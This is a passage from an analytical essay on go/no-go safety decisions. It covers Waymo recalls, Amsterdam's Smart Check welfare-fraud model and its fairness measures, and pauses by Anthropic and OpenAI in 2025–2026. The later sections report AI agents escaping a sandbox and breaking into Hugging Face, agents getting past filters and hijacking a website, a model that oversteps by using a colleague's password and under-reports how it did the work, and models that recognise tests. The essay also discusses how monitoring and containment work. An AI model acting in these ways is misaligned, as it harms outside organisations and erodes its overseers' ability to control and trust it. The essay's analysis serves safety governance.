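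Waymo replied, correctly, that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but this doesn't answer the DMV's concern. If each entry into a closed zone had a 1 in 200 chance of killing a worker, thirteen entries would mean 0.065 expected deaths, about 2% of the three that human drivers would be expected to cause over Waymo's total mileage. The fleet's average would hardly change, but road workers would face a serious new danger, which is a good reason to keep separate criteria for separate situations.

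The school bus case is similar. An Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times. At least five of these violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating whether the repair had failed. Most of the violations under investigation came after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

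Waymo reacted quickly when an empty car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026. It restricted operations in bad weather the same day and started a recall four days later, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. But in May, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

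In all three cases, monitoring found the hazard and Waymo acted, but the cars later made the same kind of mistake. The test after mitigation seems to be the weak step. Testing the cars on staged closures with unfamiliar layouts before they return to freeways would provide better evidence than replaying the closures that caused the recall.

Two federal agencies are also investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The company says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. If so, the incident may count in favour of the collision avoidance criterion, but the car may still have been driving too fast for the area.

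### A company that judges itself

Everyone who takes part in Waymo's release decision works for Waymo, which is the obvious objection to the process. The company does separate some roles. A team independent of the people who run the safety methods produces the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Favarò and colleagues present this as a protection against confirmation bias, the weakness that Leveson sees in safety cases. It probably helps with honest oversights, but the reviewers still depend on the company, and refusing a release would slow its growth.

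Waymo keeps its targets private, which strengthens the objection. After the November incidents, outsiders couldn't tell whether the cars had missed the target for obeying road closures or whether the target was too lax. A missed target would mean that the process works and the software needs repair, while a lax target would call earlier approvals into question.

Regulators also judge Waymo, since the DMV can withhold or restrict permission and NHTSA oversees recalls. However, much of what these agencies know comes from the company or from incidents that have already happened. IIHS considers the federal data inadequate for continuous monitoring of a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. If companies had to give the DMV their targets before each release,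 the department could check the results against them without running the whole review itself.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to reduce unlawful welfare payments while investigating fewer people who had done nothing wrong. An investigation can be distressing even for someone entitled to benefits, because officials may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In its documents, the city set aims that a trial could test: fewer investigations, a higher share of rejections among the people investigated, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than human caseworkers.

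In response to a records request, the city gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* several versions of the model and data on its results, according to the Pulitzer Center. Most of what follows comes from the technical account in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself. It couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results.

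Smart Check scored each application using 15 pieces of information. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says these covered matters such as housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator. According to the register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

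The model didn't use gender or nationality directly, but other information could stand in for them. It was also trained on past investigations, in which staff had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, so the model was learning from the same judgements it was supposed to improve on.

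#### Four definitions of fairness

The first version of the model gave these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged people whom it flags wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: share of the whole group whom it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
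| False positive rate: share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treats Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, but non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It regarded the false discovery rate as mainly a measure of efficiency.

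The choice can widen the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. If the model kept flagging 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, their false positive share would fall to 13.70% only if their false discovery rate fell to about 25.8%. The gap in false discovery rates would then grow from about 6 to 14 percentage points, making a flag much less reliable for a Dutch applicant than for a non-Dutch one.

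When groups differ in the share of applications that really need investigation, a model that wrongly flags some applications can't equalise the flagged share, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate all at once. If two groups had the same flagged share and the same false discovery rate, the share of all applications wrongly flagged would also be the same in each group. That share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of applications with nothing to investigate, which differs between the groups, so the false positive rates would have to differ. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed in these conditions, but the guarantee only rules out equalising all three measures, and a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together.

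#### The first bias and its repair

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

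The caseworkers had biases too, but different ones. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western background and being worth investigating. After the model was retrained, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal.

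The repair addressed only nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. Still, the model now looked fairer than the caseworkers on most characteristics, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

#### The pilot and the decision to stop

For about three months in 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports gives the pilot's dates as June to August, while the city's register entry lists April to July.

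The bias returned, but against different groups. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also failed at its main task, because investigations went up while each was about as likely as before to find something. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

The city could probably have fixed some of this by raising the threshold, which would have reduced the number of investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 was likely too low for ordinary applications. It is much less clear how the city could have removed the new bias, because nobody established why it had reversed. The published comparison gives no confidence interval for the 22%, so part of it may be due to chance. Even so, the pilot gave the city little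 reason to believe it had the fairer and more effective system it had promised.

#### Opposition that didn't depend on the scores

Some people opposed the project from the start, including members of Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body made up partly of benefit recipients and their advocates. Narrowing the gap between groups doesn't address the objection that welfare applicants shouldn't be screened for suspicious patterns at all.

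Recent Dutch history gives this view some support. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* discusses the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and an algorithm played a leading role. It also describes a model in Rotterdam that targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

The city could reply that someone has to check applications, and that the caseworkers it already relied on were biased too. This is a good answer to the claim that a model introduces unfairness into a fair process, but a weaker one to people who would rather spend the money on helping applicants fill in their forms correctly. The city should have considered that alternative when it set the scope of the project, because every later test compared Smart Check only with caseworkers.

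### What made each decision possible

Amsterdam set its aims and its measure of fairness before the pilot, so officials couldn't quietly switch to a more flattering measure afterwards. It is less clear how large a gap on that measure the city would have tolerated. Waymo also sets its targets in advance, but it keeps them private, so no one outside the company can hold it to them.

Both organisations had encouraging results before live use, and both then found faults that those results hadn't revealed. Amsterdam's pilot was realistic because it used new applications and had real consequences, so people were wrongly investigated to produce the evidence. The model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have preserved the comparison and exposed fewer people to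 the model.

A short trial works better for a welfare model than for a driverless car. Smart Check made mistakes every week, so three months were enough to reveal a pattern. Freeway closures are rarer, and a new version of Waymo's software could complete its gradual rollout without encountering a difficult one. Waymo therefore has to stage rare events rather than rely on a trial to produce them.

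Amsterdam also had less to lose by stopping. It could return to its previous process and had no competitor to take its applicants, so under the stopping rule even a modest probability of harm was reason enough to stop. Waymo loses income and possibly its lead when it stops, which is a reason to let someone outside the company make the decision. The DMV's ability to ban the cars from freeways but leave them on city streets helps, because regulators will probably hesitate less over a partial stop than a full shutdown.

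All of this depended on Amsterdam having looked for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Even if officials in Rotterdam or at CNAF had been willing to stop using their models, they had no measured difference between groups to act on.

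## Go and no-go decisions by AI developers

Frontier developers face closer competition than Amsterdam's welfare office did, and they usually have no earlier process to return to. Even so, between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted several models, shelved one, and interrupted or postponed training three times.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the safeguards its policy required for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic had not determined that the model could do this. According to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*, it activated the safeguards as a precaution and decided that Claude Sonnet 4, announced the same day, did not need them.

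Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score.

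These scores measure the quality of written plans, not an attacker's chance of success. The laboratory trial described earlier, which used models of about the same age, found no clear benefit for novices but couldn't rule one out. A good plan is still useful to someone with the practical skills. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a *Time* interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that a user could try to make something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

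The decision was a conditional go, and it fits the stopping rule well. The filters mainly affected conversations about weapons, so applying them unnecessarily would do little harm compared with leaving them out when they were needed. Anthropic could also remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

Three months earlier, members of the safety team had warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg article, says he ordered more tests even though competitors were about to release models and Anthropic was completing a large funding round. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Because of the threshold, the team had a specific question to answer, which probably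 made the delay easier to justify and to end.

The next threshold, ASL-4, was less ready. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close. When Opus 4 came out, the policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those detailed tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, but outsiders have a harder time checking such a claim if the company hasn't said beforehand which results would contradict it.

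### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave selected defenders early access so they could repair their systems first.

None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned cyberattacks, so the thresholds did not require this restriction. Anthropic's managers apparently judged from the model's capabilities that a general release was too dangerous. This supports allowing discretion, because a company that followed only its written thresholds could have released the model. It also means that Anthropic had no published standard for when to lift the restriction.

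Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile, second-hand account, says a Discord group gained access to the model on the first day. If so, the access controls failed almost immediately, though access by one small group is still much less dangerous than public access. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Defenders therefore had about two months. That is less than the gap between open and closed models in 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute estimated at four to eight months.

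Anthropic then made the restriction a regular arrangement. When it introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it again reserved the Mythos version for vetted organisations. Amodei has said that holding back the Mythos models probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a several-month lead. Outsiders can't easily verify this because they would need to know how Anthropic's unreleased models compared with those of its competitors.

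### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 followed a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, the agents escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the outside world, during a cybersecurity test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's servers to break in.

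Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible. Hugging Face therefore noticed before OpenAI did, which is a serious monitoring failure during a test that OpenAI was running.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Dario Amodei's September essay, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. "Sacrificed" may suggest more intention than anyone has established, but many agents did cooperate on something nobody had asked them to do.

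Testing one agent might not have revealed this, because a thousand agents can try many more routes than one. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox. A single agent will almost certainly stay inside, but if 1,200 agents work independently, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. If an agent that escapes can tell the others how, they can escape too.

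### The August training pause

In response to the breach, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs produced evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. It later said it had restarted the largest run on 28 August.

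Besides the breach, another trigger was OpenAI's finding on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. A model at that level would be much more dangerous in an insecure sandbox, so each finding made the other more serious.

Help Net Security reports that, under one of the new monitoring rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. This rule is particularly useful because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas a tired engineer at night might otherwise wait for more information. The alert itself can take up to 30 minutes, so a suspicious action could still continue for an hour, but that would be a great improvement on the July breach.

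### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a High risk, according to Bloomberg's *Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025). Eight months later, it had a model that might reach the Critical level, for which its framework specified no safeguards.

This made the uncertainty harder to handle than it had been for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 without knowing whether the model needed it, because its policy already described it. OpenAI first had to decide what protection would be adequate for Astra. In the meantime, it allowed some training and testing of Astra in environments that met its new security standards and kept much of the rest paused.

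Whether the partial pause satisfied the framework's rule on halting development of Critical models depends on when the rule began to apply. On 7 August OpenAI said only that Astra might be Critical, and it did not confirm this until 1 September. A developer can always delay confirmation a little longer, so a better rule would apply as soon as the developer can no longer rule out that the model meets the threshold.

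OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after the confirmation, first to a limited set of users. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes the training pause before the release. This was again a conditional go. The highest threshold in OpenAI's framework changed how the company developed and released the model, but did not prevent its release.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

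In the week before 28 September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It had disclosed several cases of agents exceeding their instructions, some involving US government websites. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says the agents accessed publicly available information on the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites. The Press Trust of India instead attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

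None of this did nearly as much damage as the Hugging Face breach, but it was still a good reason to stop, because an agent had got past one of the controls after OpenAI spent August improving containment. Testers can learn more from a small failure that happens after a repair than from a large earlier one.

In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." Although this is phrased like an acceptance criterion, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had met it. A checkable criterion would be "No agent reaches the internet in 3,000 attempts with the new filter."

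On 28 September, OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI researchers had raised these concerns.

Jain described a trade-off between overstepping and laziness (giving up too easily). GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If a user asks an agent to update a locked file, a lazy agent stops, while an overstepping one finds a colleague's password and uses it to open the file. The overstepping agent would score higher on a test that counted only completed tasks.

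A small increase in overstepping can outweigh a large drop in abandoned tasks. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks with an obstacle, an old model abandons 300 and oversteps twice, while a new one abandons 100 and oversteps ten times. If each abandoned task costs €5, the new model saves €1,000 but oversteps eight more times, so it is worse if overstepping costs more than €125 on average. A single misused password could easily cost more than that.

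The problem with reporting makes overstepping more dangerous. A user who knows that the agent used a colleague's password can change the password and tell the agent not to do it again. If the agent says only that it has updated the file, the user has no reason to check how it did so.

Neither fault depended on a capability threshold. After the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a release, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a clear application of that promise. It was also the closest OpenAI's sequence came to a plain no-go, although Beaumont calls it a delay and a repaired version may follow.

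### Safety cases and staged reviews for training

The incidents of 2026 happened before release, when a safety case for the finished product would not yet exist. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore apply something like a safety case to reinforcement learning itself. The Indian Express describes three parts, each covering a different question about a training run.

1. **Alignment training: is the run teaching the model to misbehave?** A model that cheats and gets a high score learns to cheat more. OpenAI recommends cleaning the training tasks, checking them by hand and penalising attempts to exploit the test environment. It also advises developers to track how often models recognise a test and to set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks innocent could teach the model to hide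 what it is doing.
2. **Containment: could the model get out if it tried?** Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service it can touch, then close the gaps. This needs its own safety analysis, since it involves asking a capable model to break out.
3. **Monitoring: would somebody notice and stop it?** The system should detect nearly all misaligned actions, even at the cost of some false alarms. A serious alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run. Developers should also keep records that no one can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

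Together these could support a claim such as "continuing this run for another week will not cause serious harm outside the company". The claim holds if any one of the three protections works, but they can fail together. A model that has learned to recognise tests may appear well aligned and also avoid the actions that the monitors flag.

OpenAI's later requirement for evidence of alignment throughout training makes sense because a model's behaviour changes as it learns. Suppose a reward begins to encourage overstepping on day 15 of a 60-day run. A team that reviews the model every ten days would find the problem on day 20 and could return to the version from day 10, losing only ten days of work. If the team reviewed the model only at the end, the model would have practised overstepping for 45 days before the team found the problem.

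Staged reviews also reduce the work lost by stopping at any one review, which should make stopping more likely. A manager who must choose on day 60 between releasing a flawed model and discarding two months of computing has a strong reason to accept the flaw. However, more reviews give the team more chances to pass by luck, so each review should consider earlier results as well as its own.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The July breach happened during reinforcement learning, a stage that most earlier policies treated mainly as preparation for the real decision.

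### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

In July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, and in early September it reported another case. In August it raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". It did not announce a long training delay until 30 November, in Amodei's second essay on pacing AI development.

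News reports disagreed on whether Anthropic was delaying training or a release. The Associated Press story, as carried by the television station WPXI, mentioned only training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mostly described a delay in training, despite its headline. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opened by reporting that a release would be delayed six weeks.

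The essay settles the question. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until Anthropic can improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. He describes the training delay separately. General releases were therefore paused too, but for a different reason and without a fixed length. The essay covers four measures:

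| Measure | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the next model | Better protection of the weights from theft, and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard Anthropic wants for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
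| Limits on internal use of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| A wait before a new frontier model assists research on future models | Time to study the model first | 14 days |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the release pause either began after that date or applied only to newer models.

#### Why the training was late

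Amodei said that no security or safety incident had caused the training delay. Some critics suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Others linked the announcement to unconfirmed rumours from that weekend that the company had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption.

The best evidence of why Anthropic delayed training a new model is its share prospectus. According to Freedom Bunker, the prospectus disclosed in late October that the company had postponed pretraining the model for more than a month to strengthen protection against theft. The delay therefore began before the rumours, and the company had already explained it before the essay. A prospectus is also more credible than a blog post, because a company can face legal claims for misleading its investors. The schedule may still have slipped for other reasons as well.

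Anthropic also made expensive changes, which suggests the delay was not only for show. It had moved dozens of technical staff from training and related work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so Anthropic didn't lose six full weeks of progress.

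Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The shares closed almost 16% higher that day, so investors did not seem alarmed, but one day's price is weak evidence of how much a delay harms a company.

#### What a 14-day wait achieves

The 14-day rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic exempts safety work from the wait. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days.

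The shorter wait would hardly slow research, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days, and researchers work 1.8 times as fast with the old model as they would unaided, and twice as fast with the new one. Without a wait, they do 120 days' worth of unaided work in each period. With a 14-day wait, they do 14 × 1.8 + 46 × 2 = 117.2 days' worth, a loss of about 2%. With a 60-day wait, they do 108 days' worth, a loss of 10%.

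The 14 days are therefore useful mainly for finding a fault before the new model influences the next one. Two weeks may be enough to notice frequent overstepping, but probably not to catch a model that misbehaves rarely or recognises when it is being tested.

One of the thresholds for automated research in Anthropic's policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. This is awkward because METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI was much of the reason, and Freedom Bunker gives METR's estimate of AI's share of the speedup as perhaps 80%.

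METR's measure differs from the policy's, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the two measures are close enough that the company should publicly explain the difference. Above the threshold, the policy commits Anthropic to some delays and can require outside review, whereas Amodei presented the delay as voluntary.

### Thresholds, incidents and judgement

The table separates what started each decision from what the developer had written down beforehand.

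| Decision | What started it | Criterion written beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Test results near a threshold | A threshold, with its safeguards |
| Restricted access to Mythos Preview | The model's cyber abilities | No cyber threshold |
| OpenAI's August pause | The breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical | A threshold, without its safeguards |
| Limited release of GPT-6 Astra | A threshold reached | The same threshold, with safeguards written during development |
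| OpenAI's September pause | Agents that exceeded their instructions | No published criterion |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in testing | A rule that behaviour can block a release, without a published pass mark |
| Anthropic's pause in releases | Weak misuse classifiers | An internal standard, not published in measurable form |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The managers' judgement | No criterion that clearly required it |

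Capability thresholds mostly led to a conditional go. They changed the safeguards and the list of users, but no threshold alone delayed a release for long in these cases. Incidents and bad behaviour led to firmer stops. One reason may be that developers can readily respond to a dangerous capability with measures such as a filter or a vetted list of customers, but have no equally convenient response to an agent that ignores its limits, because it can do damage even when its user is honest and vetted.

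This pattern is based on eight decisions that two companies chose to announce. Thresholds may also have stopped projects that nobody outside the companies has heard of. The August pause might have been shorter if OpenAI had not had a threshold for deciding that Astra was a concern.

Relying on incidents is still a poor plan. People could survive the July breach and learn from it, but that might not be true of a first incident with a biological weapon. Developers can turn an incident into a criterion by identifying a measurement that would have revealed the danger in advance, then setting a limit on it before the next run. For the Hugging Face breach, the measurement could be the share of agents that attempt anything outside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute already collects similar figures. In late July, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by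 Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could verify the July breach better than any other event because Hugging Face had its own evidence and METR investigated. They had much less evidence when an incident had no victim willing to speak. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, and that OpenAI officials had kept the incident quiet (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). Google disclosed the same month, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

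Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but finds that neither company shows evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect its intellectual property. He also doubts that a company that wanted to manipulate required risk reports would find it hard.

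METR's November findings show the limits of this access. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Other people could therefore read METR's conclusion but not fully check it. This is better than having only the company's word, but readers must instead trust an evaluator that needs the company's continued permission to work there.

Developers could make a modest improvement by publishing the condition for resuming whenever they announce a pause. If Anthropic had published the detection rate it requires of its misuse classifiers, an evaluator could confirm the result by reporting a single number, without revealing how the classifiers work.

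### For and against slowing down

Supporters of slowing down argue that safety research needs more time than the present pace allows. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his September proposal in general terms. OpenAI has said it wants international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

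Amodei and Altman had declined to sign a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Amodei says the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant cyberattacks. The July breach lends this argument some support, since an agent that can break into a company raises different concerns from a chatbot. Other critics of the letter, such as the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm AI was already doing. Delaying the next model does little to reduce that harm.

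Some people who want more caution consider the recent steps far too small. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it raised $30 billion, without claiming that one caused the other. These critics think a voluntary six-week delay can't replace a commitment that a company must keep even when doing so hurts its business.

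Opponents of slowing down make different arguments. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, calls warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives", and President Trump has called the worry a hoax. The investor David Sacks accepts that caution is warranted but wants companies to manage the risks themselves. The breaches of 2026 are strong evidence against dismissing the risk of agents that exceed their instructions. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, so people can take the incidents seriously and still disagree with Amodei about how much to slow down.

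Competition is a stronger objection. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Amodei himself puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A single six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a legal waiting period would bind only American companies. Amodei answers that the United States can restrain Chinese development in other ways, such as controls on chip exports, and can still take reasonable precautions. This is plausible for one delay of a few weeks, but harder to defend if every new model needs a delay, unless Chinese developers face similar limits.

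Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to giving a regulator the power to stop development. He argues that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who would have that power, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competitors. California's November 2026 ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways suggests a partial answer, because the DMV banned one activity, gave its reason and stated what would end the ban. A regulator with similarly limited power could still be wrong or too close to the industry, but the company and the public would at least know which decision to contest.
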